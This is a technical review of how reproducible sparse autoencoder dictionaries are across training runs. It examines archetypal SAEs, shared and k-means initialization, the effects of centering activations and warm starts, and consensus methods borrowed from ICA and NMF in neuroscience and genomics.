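| Stable rank | 141.6 | 5.89 | 5.38 | 6.65 |
| Effective rank | 372 | 310 | 186 | 289 |
| Negative interference | 135.7 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

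The first two rows show the main result. The RA-SAE matches the agreement of the older methods and explains only 0.18 percentage points less variance than TopK. An SAE with an L1 penalty fell between the two on agreement, at 0.710, but explained only 83.94% of the variance. Semi-NMF matches the RA-SAE's agreement even though it doesn't keep its atoms in the hull.

The third row is one minus the cosine between an atom and the most similar activation in the data, averaged over the atoms. A typical RA-SAE atom has a cosine of 0.94 with its most similar activation. Fel and colleagues count this as an advantage because such an atom represents something the model actually produces. I find it slightly worrying too, because an atom that closely resembles a whole activation may contain the mixture of concepts that the SAE was meant to separate.

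Coherence is the highest cosine between any two atoms of the same dictionary. The RA-SAE's coherence is 0.973, so at least two of its atoms are near-duplicates. But this maximum doesn't show how common near-duplicates are among the dictionary's roughly two million pairs of atoms.

Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values of $D$ divided by the largest of those squares. It is low when many atoms point partly in the same direction. If all atoms have length one, as the paper's definitions assume, its inverse is the average squared cosine between the atoms and the direction they share most. A typical atom then has a cosine of about 0.41 with that direction in the RA-SAE and 0.08 in the TopK SAE. Effective rank, which responds less to a single dominant direction, falls only from 372 to 310, so the dictionary has not collapsed onto a few directions.

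Fel and colleagues treat a lower stable rank as better because it may reflect higher-level structure among the concepts. However, a component shared by all the atoms would also lower the stable rank, and it would explain why negative interference nearly vanishes. Negative interference increases when latents that fire together have atoms pointing in opposing directions, which is rare if all the atoms point partly in the same direction.

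Two further tests measure the quality of the dictionaries, regardless of how well they agree across runs. The plausibility benchmark takes the weight vector that a vision model's classifier uses for each class and finds the atom most closely aligned with it. The score is the average alignment, which is 1 if every class has a perfect match. With 32,000 latents on ConvNeXt, TopK scored 0.168, the strict A-SAE 0.400 and the RA-SAE with $\delta = 1$ 0.558. On ViT the same three designs scored 0.294, 0.372 and 0.501. With only 512 latents on ConvNeXt, however, the RA-SAE with $\delta = 1$ scored 0.117, below TopK's 0.168. In the large dictionaries, the best results came from the setting that lets atoms move furthest from the hull, which makes it doubtful that the hull itself causes the improvement.

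For the soft-identifiability benchmark, Fel and colleagues built twelve datasets of synthetic images, each a collage of four objects from a set of 9 to 20, such as different gems. They gave each SAE exactly as many latents as there were objects. For each object, they measured how accurately the best single latent, with the best threshold, detected whether the object was in the image. On DINOv2, TopK's accuracy averaged 0.814 and the A-SAE's 0.948, and the gap was similar on the other three models tested. TopK's score is weaker than it looks, because always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set.

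These gains are sizeable, but the archetypal SAEs also had the advantage of starting with atoms that were cluster averages of real activations. The average activation for many similar images is already a decent guess at a class or an object. Neither benchmark includes a TopK SAE that starts from the same centroids, so the hull's contribution is unknown.

### The shared starting decoder

Initialization matters even more for the agreement result. In the published code, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each atom starts as the centroid with the same index. Every run uses the same $C$, so the archetypal runs all started with the same decoder. Their encoder weights vary, but these can affect the dictionary only through training. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random decoders.

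In *Archetypal SAEs*, a blog post on the method, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) credit the hull constraint for the agreement between runs. Brzozowski and Chung tested this by separating the effect of the constraint from that of the initialization. They used Fel and colleagues' demonstration notebook, which trains SAEs on DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits, then repeated the experiment on layer 6 of Pythia-160M with text from WikiText-103. Both times, they centered the activations and trained for 20 epochs. The matched cosine similarities in this table are 1 minus their reported distances.

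| | DINOv2: agreement | DINOv2: R² | Pythia: agreement | Pythia: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.567 | 0.573 | 0.800 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.757 | 0.542 | 0.830 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, hull constraint off | 0.932 | 0.570 | 0.888 | 0.914 |
| TopK, k-means start | 0.932 | 0.570 | 0.888 | 0.914 |

The last two rows are identical because they describe the same model. Brzozowski and Chung switched off the constraint by freezing $W$ and letting $\Lambda$ move freely from a starting value of $C$. As they note, this gives a TopK SAE whose decoder starts at the centroids, so the two rows count as one result.

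Changing only the initialization of an ordinary TopK SAE raises agreement on DINOv2 from 0.567 to 0.932 and barely worsens reconstruction. Adding the hull constraint with the same initialization lowers agreement to 0.757. The constraint looks even worse on Pythia, where archetypal runs agree only slightly more than ordinary runs with random initialization (0.830 against 0.800) and R² drops from 0.937 to 0.758. In a separate experiment, archetypal runs with different starting decoders ended with dictionaries that differed more than those from ordinary TopK runs.

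Brzozowski and Chung don't explain why a constraint would push apart two runs that start in the same place. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is the effect in the two-dimensional example, where the same learning rate moved the archetypal atom more than four times as far as the free one. Two runs that see their batches in different orders receive slightly different gradients, and if $W$ amplifies each update, it may amplify those differences as well.

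The loss in reconstruction may have a similar cause. Training through $W$ is probably harder, and 20 epochs were probably too few. Brzozowski and Chung instead regard the loss as the expected effect of a constraint, since a restricted model can't fit better than an unrestricted one. That explanation seems less likely because they centered the activations, and on centered data the hull excludes few dictionaries, if any.

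$W$ is trainable, so an atom can move across the whole hull, and the archetypal row of the table shows that the runs did diverge. Brzozowski and Chung also suggest that $\delta$ keeps the runs close by limiting how far an atom can drift from the centroids, but this would work only if $W$ stayed at its initial value.

The ablation covers only one class of images and one layer of one language model, and each score compares just two runs. Brzozowski and Chung kept the notebook's settings without searching for better ones, and they acknowledge that the constraint might help under other settings or with longer training. Their DINOv2 SAEs explain 54 to 57% of the variance, far below the 89% in the original experiments, so they don't replicate those runs. The most useful missing experiment is to train an ordinary TopK SAE from the 32,000 ImageNet centroids for the full 50 epochs. Until someone does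 this, the hull constraint might still account for part of the 0.927, but the original comparison doesn't establish this because it changed the starting point and the constraint together. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have responded publicly.

### Activations that are not centered

Brzozowski and Chung also object to the cosine itself, which measures the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, although their second coordinates are opposites. Subtracting their mean, $(10, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which have a cosine of −1.

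Activations often have a mean far from zero, which shifts all the centroids in the same direction. The average cosine between two different Pythia centroids was 0.362, and centering reduced it to 0.002. For the DINOv2 centroids, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001. A method that builds atoms from uncentered centroids therefore starts with an advantage on any cosine-based score. An ordinary SAE has much less of this advantage, because its atoms start in random directions and its bias can represent the mean.

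A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that all atoms have the same length, that each is the sum of the mean and a part perpendicular to it, and that the mean accounts for a share $s$ of each atom's squared length. If the perpendicular parts of two matched atoms have a cosine of $c$, the full atoms have a cosine of

$$s + (1 - s)\,c.$$

In this model, $s$ is also roughly the average cosine between unrelated atoms, so the DINOv2 centroids suggest a value of about 0.30. Removing the mean would then lower a reported similarity of 0.927 to 0.90. The stable rank of the RA-SAE dictionary implies an average cosine between atoms of at most 0.17, which would make the correction even smaller. The 0.30 to 0.36 inflation in stability that Brzozowski and Chung attribute to the offset applies to unrelated atoms, and the effect is much smaller for pairs that already match well. The offset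 can't explain the gap between 0.542 and 0.927, and the objection about the shared start doesn't depend on the offset.

It is unclear whether the offset affected the published results. The standardization that Fel and colleagues describe would have removed it, but Brzozowski and Chung found no centering or standardization, before k-means or during training, in the public notebook or the accompanying code library, Overcomplete. They conclude that the reported scores lack the correction. Their audit establishes this only for the notebook, since the full ImageNet experiments may have prepared their data in a separate step that is not in the public code.

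Brzozowski and Chung would not standardize a language model's activations anyway. Standardizing subtracts the mean and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so the shape of the hull would depend on the choice of coordinates, which is arbitrary in a language model's residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output). Subtracting the mean alone fixes the cosine without this drawback.

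### A reported collapse on Pythia

Another result, on a different problem, suggests that archetypal SAEs may do badly on language models. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study feature absorption, which they describe as a general concept, such as fruit, merging with its members, such as apple and banana, into a single direction. They derive the sparsity penalty above which this merging lowers the loss, and predict that it is lower for archetypal SAEs. If $a$ of the $K$ members are active in an input, the threshold shrinks by a factor of $1 - a/K$.

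Zhang and colleagues call this prediction a heuristic, and its main assumption is doubtful. They assume that an atom in the data's hull can't represent one member without including traces of the others. But in their synthetic data, an input with a single active member is exactly that member's atom, so the atom is a data point. With eight members, each active with probability 0.3, about a fifth of the inputs have a single active member. The assumption is more plausible if k-means has averaged those inputs with others.

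On Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues grouped words into families and recorded which latent responded most strongly to each word. They then calculated the share of words in each family whose strongest latent was the most common one in that family. The archetypal SAE scored 1, so every word in a family had the same strongest latent. They describe this as a collapse, but report it only in a figure caption and a sentence in an appendix, without a table.

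The measure is also weak evidence of absorption. For their main experiment, which used ordinary TopK SAEs, Zhang and colleagues preregistered a prediction that the correlation would be −0.6 or below. They found +0.41, which they traced largely to differences in family size. A score of 1 could also mean that one latent responds most strongly to every word, regardless of family, as might happen if that latent represents an uncentered mean. They did not compare seeds, and two runs that both collapsed in this way could still agree almost perfectly.

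## Shared and data-based initial weights

A shared starting dictionary can raise an agreement score without making training any more reproducible. To tell stability from stabilization, Brzozowski and Chung follow the distance between two runs throughout training. Their measure is the mean minimum cosine distance. If $a_i^{(t)}$ and $b_j^{(t)}$ are the atoms of the two runs after $t$ steps, it is

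$$M_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\,\min_j\,\bigl(1 - \cos(a_i^{(t)}, b_j^{(t)})\bigr).$$

This matches each atom to its nearest neighbour, which takes little enough compute to repeat every hundred steps. Two runs are stable if $M_t$ is small at the last step, whatever $M_0$ was. They stabilize if $M_0$ is large and $M_t$ falls during training. Brzozowski and Chung set no threshold for "large", but a natural reference point is the distance between two sets of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, which is about 0.87.

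### Cases that separate the two

If every run starts with the same random dictionary and trains only the encoder, the distance between the runs' dictionaries stays at zero. The runs are perfectly stable, but their agreement has nothing to do with the data. Other scores might not expose the problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that some SAEs with a random, frozen encoder or decoder reconstruct activations as well as fully trained ones and get comparable interpretability scores. With a frozen decoder, only 0.5% of the latents were dead. The codes could still differ between runs, because each run trains its own encoder and Nelson and colleagues proved that some dictionaries allow several equally good codes for one input.

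Two runs that start with identical weights, encoder included, but get their batches in different orders can show how long the effect of a shared start lasts. They can't show stabilization, because the distance between them starts at zero and can only rise. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained one such pair of TopK runs on Pythia-70M, along with six runs that differed in both initial weights and batch order. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and $k = 32$. After about 200 million activations, overlap at a cosine threshold of 0.9 had fallen to 0.300 for the pair with the same start and risen to 0.198 between runs with different starts.

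Most of the initial agreement was gone, at least by this strict threshold. The remaining gap of about 0.10 is a rough estimate, based on a single pair, of what the shared start still contributed. Li also kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so the updates stayed noisy to the end. A decaying rate might have preserved more of the start.

Sharing initial weights also made the codes only slightly more consistent between runs. Li measured how well the connections between latents in adjacent layers of one run could be rebuilt from those of another run. Using only the latents that were active in the other run lowered the score by 0.38 between runs with different initial weights and by 0.34 for the pair with shared initial weights. Most of that loss came from latents that narrowly missed being among the $k$ largest.

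The hardest case to classify is a pair of runs that each compute their own k-means centroids from different samples of the data. Their initial dictionaries are closer to each other than random ones would be, but not identical. If the distance between them falls during training, then training has a stabilizing effect, whereas if it stays level, the agreement comes from the clustering. Agreement from clustering would still be evidence about the data, since two separate samples led to similar centroids, but it wouldn't show that the SAE's loss favours one dictionary. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

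### The trajectory experiment

Brzozowski and Chung tracked $M_t$ on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Their SAEs had 4,096 latents with $k = 20$ and trained for about 24,400 steps on 50 million tokens of the Pile. They centered the activations and computed 4,096 centroids from 500,000 tokens for the archetypal runs.

| | Distance at the start | Distance after 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, different random starts | high | about 0.17 |
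| Archetypal, different random starts | about 0.88 | about 0.35 |
| Archetypal, shared k-means start | 0 | about 0 |

The first row shows stabilization. Two unrelated dictionaries moved most of the way toward each other, and only the data and the training procedure could have brought them together. The second row also shows stabilization, but Brzozowski and Chung estimate that it happened at roughly half the rate of ordinary TopK. Their estimate is about right if the distance shrinks by a constant factor per step and the TopK runs started at the chance level of 0.87. The difference is smaller in absolute terms, since the archetypal distance fell by 0.53 and the TopK distance by about 0.70.

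The slower convergence may not be entirely due to the hull constraint. Brzozowski and Chung drew the mixing weights $W$ and the offsets $\Lambda$ at random for each run. If the random weights spread an atom over thousands of centered centroids, the centroids nearly cancel, and the atom starts out short and points mostly in the direction of its offset. Training must then also correct this poor start. A fairer test would start each run from a different random selection of centroids, which requires more centroids than latents. This experiment used equal numbers of each, so every selection would have produced the same dictionary in a different order.

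For the third row, Brzozowski and Chung claim that $\delta$ keeps the two runs within $2\delta$ of each other. The difference between the same atom in the two runs is

$$a_i - b_i = (W_i - W'_i)\,C + (\Lambda_i - \Lambda'_i).$$

The second term has length at most $2\delta$. The first term is zero if $W$ stays at its starting value in both runs, but otherwise it can be as long as the largest distance between two centroids. The claim also applies a limit on Euclidean distance to cosine distance. Cosine distance can never exceed 2, and the experiment used $\delta = 1$, so the plotted curve could not have exceeded the limit of $2\delta$. If $W$ stayed fixed, the correct limit for an atom that starts at a centroid of length $R > \delta$ would be $2\delta^2/R^2$, which is 0.02 for $R = 10$.

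The flat curve is also hard to reconcile with Brzozowski and Chung's endpoint table, in which archetypal runs with a shared start finished 0.170 apart on the same layer. The table comes from the separate WikiText-103 experiment and uses one-to-one matching, but the change of metric probably explains little of the difference. Training length is a more likely explanation. If each of the 20 epochs covered the full corpus of about 100 million words, the runs in the table trained on at least 40 times as much text as those behind the curve, so $W$ had far more time to change.

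Batch order might matter as well. Brzozowski and Chung say they follow the convention of varying the initial weights between runs. If both runs in the flat curve used the same batches, only differences in their encoders could have made them diverge. Plotting each run's distance from its own starting dictionary would help, because the curve is flat at zero whether the atoms never move or move together.

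### What each starting point sets

The simplest method is to draw the encoder and decoder weights separately at random and set the biases to zero, as in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The table compares the alternatives with random initialization. A dash means there seems to be no published measurement on a real model's activations.

| Starting point | Agreement between runs | Reconstruction | Dead latents |
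|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder equal to the decoder's transpose | – | better | fewer |
| Bias at the center of the data | – | better on synthetic data | far fewer on some models |
| Atoms from data points | – | – | – |
| Atoms from principal components | – | – | – |
| Atoms from shared k-means centroids | higher | similar or slightly worse | – |
| Atoms pooled from earlier SAEs | higher | similar | – |

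Setting the encoder to the decoder's transpose makes each latent useful from the first step. Take one latent with a unit-length atom $a$ and a positive activation $z$, and ignore all the others. Using it changes the squared error by

$$\|x - z\,a\|^2 - \|x\|^2 = z^2 - 2z\,(a \cdot x).$$

If the encoder row equals the atom, $z = a \cdot x$ and the error falls by $(a \cdot x)^2$. If the row is an unrelated random direction, $a \cdot x$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so on average the latent adds $z^2$ to the error. Training therefore starts by lowering the latent's activation, which probably helps to kill the latent.

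On GPT-2 Small with 128,000 latents, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that this tied start substantially improves reconstruction. With 2 million latents, most of the reduction in dead latents came from combining it with an auxiliary loss, which trains inactive latents on the error left by the active ones. But a tied start doesn't give two runs any more in common, because it only links each encoder row to its own atom, and the atoms are still random. Li used tied starts, as did Paulo and Belrose, and the runs in both studies still disagreed widely.

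The bias accounts for whatever all inputs share. If the activations have mean $\mu$, a latent with encoder row $w$ gets the score $w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$. When $\mu$ is large, the first term dominates, so the same latents score highest on every input and the rest never fire. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) follows a common recipe that starts the bias at the geometric median of a data sample, the point with the smallest total distance to the sample. Outliers affect the geometric median less than they affect the mean. The recipe also starts each encoder row parallel to its atom and scales the rows to match the length of the inputs, though the scaling made little difference.

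How much centering helps depends on the model. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the mean from the data itself. On one layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with an auxiliary loss. With centering, almost none were dead at any point in training. Centering made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia. It could improve agreement between runs only indirectly. A latent that never fires may keep its random starting atom, which has no counterpart in another run, so fewer dead latents should mean fewer failed matches.

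Initializing the atoms with data points gives them some of the data's structure from the start. The blog post *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* tests this on synthetic data with 256 to 1,024 true features in 128 dimensions. With raw data points as atoms, the average true feature had a cosine of about 0.65 with its nearest atom before training, compared with less than 0.30 for an orthogonal random start. Yet the random start reached 0.99 sooner. The post attributes this to samples of data points tending to miss rare features, or to contain them only in mixtures with common ones. Picking out outliers, or subtracting cluster centroids from data points, sped up training by as much as 10% in some settings, but the post describes these results as inconsistent. It measures only recovery of the true features, so it is unknown whether runs with different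 samples would have agreed more.

Principal components depend only on the data, apart from their signs, so runs initialized with them on the same data would start almost identically. But there are at most $d$ of them, too few to fill a dictionary several times that size, and they are perpendicular to each other.

K-means can supply thousands of atoms, and it is the only one of these data-based starts with a measured effect on agreement. In Brzozowski and Chung's ablation, ordinary TopK runs that started from the same centroids agreed much more than runs with random starts. They suggest that atoms that start near dense regions of the data need to move less during training, so batch order affects them less. But the shared centroids gave the atoms better starting positions and also gave every run the same ones, so the experiment does not separate these two effects. Computing separate centroids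 for each run would test the first, and sharing a random decoder across runs would test the second.

Dead latents can inflate the similarity between runs that share a start. Suppose a tenth of the latents never fire in either run and their atoms keep their initial values. These atoms match at a cosine of about 0.13 with different random starts but match perfectly with a shared start, so sharing a start adds about 0.09 to the average cosine. Comparisons of runs with a shared start should therefore exclude dead latents. Brzozowski and Chung do not report how many they had.

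### Warm starts from an existing SAE

A warm start copies a trained SAE and continues training it, often on new data or with a new loss. The usual reason is to save compute. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) train SAEs to preserve the language model's output, which takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. They suggest starting from ordinary SAEs when training a version that also has to reproduce the activations of later layers, because the two kinds learn fairly similar atoms.

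Braun and colleagues also found that both of these kinds of SAE learned similar atoms from different seeds, while SAEs trained on the output alone learned quite different atoms. Starting all the output-only runs from one trained SAE might make them agree, but it would hide that their loss allows many different dictionaries.

To build a warm start, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of many independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and filled a new dictionary with the 16,384 atoms most likely to reappear in other runs. After brief tuning, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained fewer unstable atoms. A dictionary of the atoms least likely to reappear did much worse. The new dictionary's agreement with other runs is more meaningful than agreement between two copies of one SAE, because those runs started from different weights. But its atoms were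 selected for that agreement. Further training also made some of them less likely to reappear, so reconstruction seems to benefit from a few atoms that other runs don't learn.

### Uses of a shared start

The main practical benefit is that latents can keep their numbers after retraining. If latent 512 responded to percent signs before, it may well still do so, and whoever labelled it can check the old label instead of starting again. The check needs to cover both the atom and the inputs on which the latent fires, because either can change. Even if every label still fits, a fresh run might not have found the same latents.

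Researchers who study how a language model changes during training have a similar need. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a new SAE at each checkpoint and matches latents between consecutive ones. It counts unmatched latents as features that were born or died. Two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint would also leave many latents unmatched, so some of these births and deaths may be differences between SAE runs. As a control, the paper includes a replication with independent initial weights.

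*Learning to Read Out* (2026) analyses the matrix that Pythia-160M uses to turn its final activations into next-token scores. An SAE trained on the last checkpoint failed on early ones, so one SAE could not be copied to every checkpoint. Separate SAEs for 32 checkpoints reconstructed each one, but they used many more active latents, whose numbering did not match across checkpoints. A joint dictionary with a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint did work, but it needed extra parameters.

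The SAE for each checkpoint can be given a warm start from the previous checkpoint's SAE, and *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) builds a continual series of SAEs in a similar way. A warm start should reduce the number of features that falsely seem to appear or disappear between checkpoints, but it also favours continuity, because a latent can keep its old atom after the model has stopped using the feature. One control is to train two SAEs on the same checkpoint from the same initial weights, with different batches. Any difference between them is noise, and Li's shared-start runs suggest that it can be large.

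## Consensus components from repeated ICA and matrix factorization

Long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, brain researchers and geneticists found that ICA and matrix factorization could give different components in different runs. They usually accepted this variation and ran the method many times, pooled the components from all the runs, clustered the similar ones, and summarized each cluster with a single consensus component.

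### Two older decompositions and why their runs differ

Independent component analysis (ICA) treats each measurement as a mixture of hidden sources that vary independently. For example, a sensor on the scalp picks up brain activity together with eye movements and the heartbeat. The model is $x = As$, where the columns of $A$ correspond to an SAE's atoms and $s$ to its code. ICA looks for a matrix $W$ that recovers the sources as $s = Wx$. It chooses $W$ to make the recovered sources as non-Gaussian as possible, because a mixture of independent signals is usually closer to a Gaussian than the signals themselves. At most one source can be Gaussian, because two Gaussian sources with equal variance stay independent under any rotation, so the data couldn't determine their directions.

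Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) needs data without negative entries, such as the activity of thousands of genes in a set of tissue samples. It approximates the data matrix $X$ as a product $GH$, where $G$ and $H$ also have no negative entries. Each column of $G$ is a component, here a pattern of gene activity, and each column of $H$ lists how much of every component one sample contains. Components cannot cancel each other, so they tend to look like recognizable parts of the data.

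Both methods usually start from random values and improve them until they reach a local optimum. In *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, Kotliar, Veres and colleagues (2019) ran NMF 200 times on the same simulated data and got noticeably different components. These runs often split one true gene program across several components or merged several programs into one. A perfect optimizer wouldn't remove all the variation. Himberg and Hyvärinen (2003) point out in *Icasso* that, for ICA, real data never follow the model exactly, so several optima may be equally good, and that a finite sample adds statistical error even when the model is right.

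### Clustering components with Icasso

Icasso is Himberg and Hyvärinen's software for finding out which ICA components are reliable. A journal article with Fabrizio Esposito followed in 2004. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run FastICA, a common ICA algorithm, many times. Each run gets a new random start, a new resample of the data, or both. New starts test the algorithm, and resampling tests whether there is enough data.
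2. Pool the components from all runs and compute the absolute correlation $\sigma_{ij}$ between the signals of every two components. The absolute value is there because ICA can't determine a component's sign.
3. Put each component in its own cluster, then repeatedly merge the two clusters with the highest average similarity. The user decides how many clusters to keep.
4. Score each cluster for how compact and isolated it is.
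5. Choose a representative from each cluster. Aalto University's *Icasso documentation* calls it the centrotype, the component most similar to the others in its cluster.

The score for a cluster $C$ is the average similarity inside it minus the average similarity between its members and everything outside it:

$$I_q(C) = \frac{1}{|C|^2}\sum_{i,j \in C}\sigma_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|\,|\bar{C}|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in \bar{C}}\sigma_{ij}.$$

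Here $\bar{C}$ is the set of components outside the cluster. A score of 1 means the cluster's members are identical and unrelated to any component outside the cluster. The Hungarian matching used for SAEs gives each atom exactly one partner, but an Icasso cluster can contain two components from one run and none from another.

Himberg and Hyvärinen tried this on a two-minute recording of the brain's magnetic field. They reduced 122 channels to 20 dimensions and ran FastICA 15 times with different random starts, which gave 300 components. They then grouped the components into 20 clusters. Six of the seven best clusters captured all the strong disturbances already known to be in the recording: eye movements (two clusters), biting (two), the heartbeat and a digital watch. The other, ranked fourth, was just as reproducible, but they had no physiological explanation for it.

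The number of clusters was harder to settle. One index had a minimum at 9 and a second at 13, two others gave 12 and 21, and another two always gave 2. Cutting at 13 clusters instead of 20 left the 11 best clusters intact and merged the other nine into two. $I_q$ depends on a cluster's members and on the components outside it, but not on how those outside components are grouped, so the 11 intact clusters kept the same scores. In this recording, the choice between 13 and 20 clusters affected only components that were already doubtful.

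### Clustering samples with a consensus matrix

Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, used repeated NMF runs to look for types of cancer. They compared how the runs grouped the tissue samples rather than comparing the components themselves. In each run with $k$ components, they assigned every sample to its strongest component. Each entry of the consensus matrix $\bar{C}$ is the share of runs that put a given pair of samples in the same group. If the grouping is reproducible, every entry is close to 0 or 1. The matrix typically took 20 to 100 runs to settle.

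Brunet and colleagues computed one number for each $k$, the cophenetic correlation. They treated $1 - \bar{C}_{ij}$ as the distance between samples $i$ and $j$ and built a tree by average linkage, the merging rule that Icasso uses. The height at which two samples' branches join in the tree is a second distance between them, and the cophenetic correlation is the correlation between the two sets of distances. It equals 1 when all the runs agree, and they looked for values of $k$ beyond which it drops.

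| Data | Samples | Reproducible $k$ | Comparison with known types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukemia | 38 | 2, 3, 4 | at $k=3$, all three types with two samples misplaced |
| Medulloblastoma, a brain tumour | 34 | 2, 3, 5 | at $k=5$, seven of nine samples of a known subtype in one group |
| Three brain tumours and normal tissue | 34 | up to 4 | at $k=4$, all four types with two samples misplaced |

These are good results for a method that does not use the labels. But the fourth leukemia group was also reproducible, and Brunet and colleagues could not say what it meant biologically.

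The cophenetic correlation can also be perfect when runs disagree. Suppose half the runs group five samples as {A, B, C}, {D}, {E} and the other half as {A, B}, {C}, {D, E}. The distance is 0 between A and B, 0.5 between C and either of them, 0.5 between D and E, and 1 for all other pairs. A tree reproduces these distances exactly, so the correlation is 1. The correlation measures how well a tree fits the consensus matrix, so it is best to look at the matrix as well.

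*Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data* objects to the consensus matrix for a different reason. The matrix is built by assigning each sample to its strongest component, which hides any overlap between components. Two overlapping components may produce four kinds of sample. The matrix would be even less suitable for SAEs, because a token in the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues has 64 active latents and the assignment would ignore 63 of them.

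### Consensus NMF

Kotliar and colleagues wanted the components themselves. Their data record the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells, and a cell usually runs several gene programs at once. One program might make it a muscle cell while another prepares it to divide. Their consensus NMF works as follows:

1. Run NMF $R$ times with $K$ components and different seeds, scale every component to length one, and pool all $RK$ of them.
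2. For each component, compute the average distance to its $\rho R$ nearest neighbours in the pool, and discard the component if the average exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With $\rho = 0.3$, the setting used throughout the paper, a program has to appear in roughly 30% of the runs to survive.
3. Sort the remaining components into $K$ clusters with k-means.
4. Take the median of each cluster, gene by gene, as the consensus component.
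5. Hold these components fixed and refit how much of each one every cell uses, by non-negative least squares.

The last step is necessary because the usages from the original runs correspond to slightly different components. Refitting again with the usages fixed converts the components to ordinary units of gene activity and adds genes that the first stage left out.

The simulated data had 15,000 cells of 13 types, plus one activity program shared by four of the types. At a false discovery rate of 5%, consensus NMF found 61% of the genes in the activity program, and a consensus version of ICA found 57%. Grouping the cells by their true labels, which is about the best any clustering of cells could do, found 56%. Combining runs helped most for the methods whose runs varied most, including NMF.

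On 52,600 cells from lab-grown brain tissue, Kotliar and colleagues found 31 programs. Many cell types shared three of these: two phases of cell division and a response to low oxygen that the original study had missed. On 15,011 neurons from the visual cortex of mice, they found 20 programs, including several that switch on when mice raised in the dark see light. One of these reappeared in another dataset of 1,573 neurons, with a correlation of 0.645. This is better evidence than any agreement between seeds because the second dataset came from different mice in a different experiment.

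Agreement between seeds can also be misleading. When Kotliar and colleagues applied the method to pancreas cells from four people, it gave several cell types two programs each, one for donors 1 and 3 and one for donors 2 and 4. Repeated runs could find this split consistently because it was in the data, but it reflected differences between the donors, and perhaps in how the samples were processed, rather than two kinds of cell.

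### An example with one stray component

Three runs with two components each are enough to show how the steps interact. Components $a_1$ and $b_1$ come from run 1, $a_2$ and $b_2$ from run 2, and $a_3$ and $s$ from run 3. Each has length one, up to rounding.

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.96 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
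| $b_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $b_2$ | 0 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 |
| $s$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

The $a$ components have cosines of at least 0.92 with each other, and so do the $b$ components. Run 3 merged the two programs into $s$, which has a cosine of about 0.7 with all the others.

With cosine as the similarity and three clusters, Icasso's score is 0.73 for the $a$ cluster, 0.80 for the $b$ cluster and 0.31 for $s$ alone. With two clusters, $s$ narrowly joins the $b$ cluster (an average cosine of 0.693, against 0.688 with the $a$ cluster) and lowers that cluster's score to 0.62. The score for $s$ alone is low, as it should be for a stray component, because $s$ resembles all the others. But a stray component perpendicular to all the others would get the maximum score of 1, since a cluster with one member is always compact. A cluster's size therefore matters as much as its score.

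The filter in consensus NMF is meant to remove components like $s$ before clustering. If the filter uses one neighbour, the distance is 0.77 for $s$ and 0.28 for everything else, so any threshold in between removes only $s$. With two neighbours, the average distances of the $b$ components rise to 0.52 and 0.54, because each has only one good match. A threshold of 0.6 keeps them, but a threshold of 0.5 removes a program that two of the three runs found.

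The median of the $a$ cluster is $(0.96, 0, 0, 0)$, which points exactly along gene 1. The mean is about $(0.97, 0, 0.09, 0.09)$, so it includes a little of each run's error.

### Choosing thresholds and the number of components

Kotliar and colleagues chose $\tau$ separately for each of their five datasets, using values from 0.03 to 0.10 to cut off the long tail of the distance distribution. For vectors of length one, a distance of $\tau$ corresponds to a cosine of $1 - \tau^2/2$, so even the loosest threshold requires a cosine of about 0.995.

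Others have used much looser thresholds. *Epigenetic modulation of stromal cell states underpins pathological tissue niches* used 0.2 for gene activity, which removed 5% of the components, and 2.0 for another data type. A threshold of 2.0 can't remove anything, because two non-negative vectors of length one are never more than $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart. These choices might not have changed the final programs much, but if a paper doesn't report its threshold, readers can't tell how closely components had to agree to count as "consensus" components.

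The number of components matters more, and stability is a popular way to choose it. The idea is that runs with too few components will merge programs in different ways, and runs with too many will split them in different ways. Wu and colleagues introduced stability-driven NMF, which is based on this idea, in 2016. *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions* describes the method's instability score as the average dissimilarity between the dictionaries of all pairs of runs. One version of the score matches components with the Hungarian algorithm, so it is close to one minus the matched cosine similarity used for SAEs, except that it uses correlations instead of cosines.

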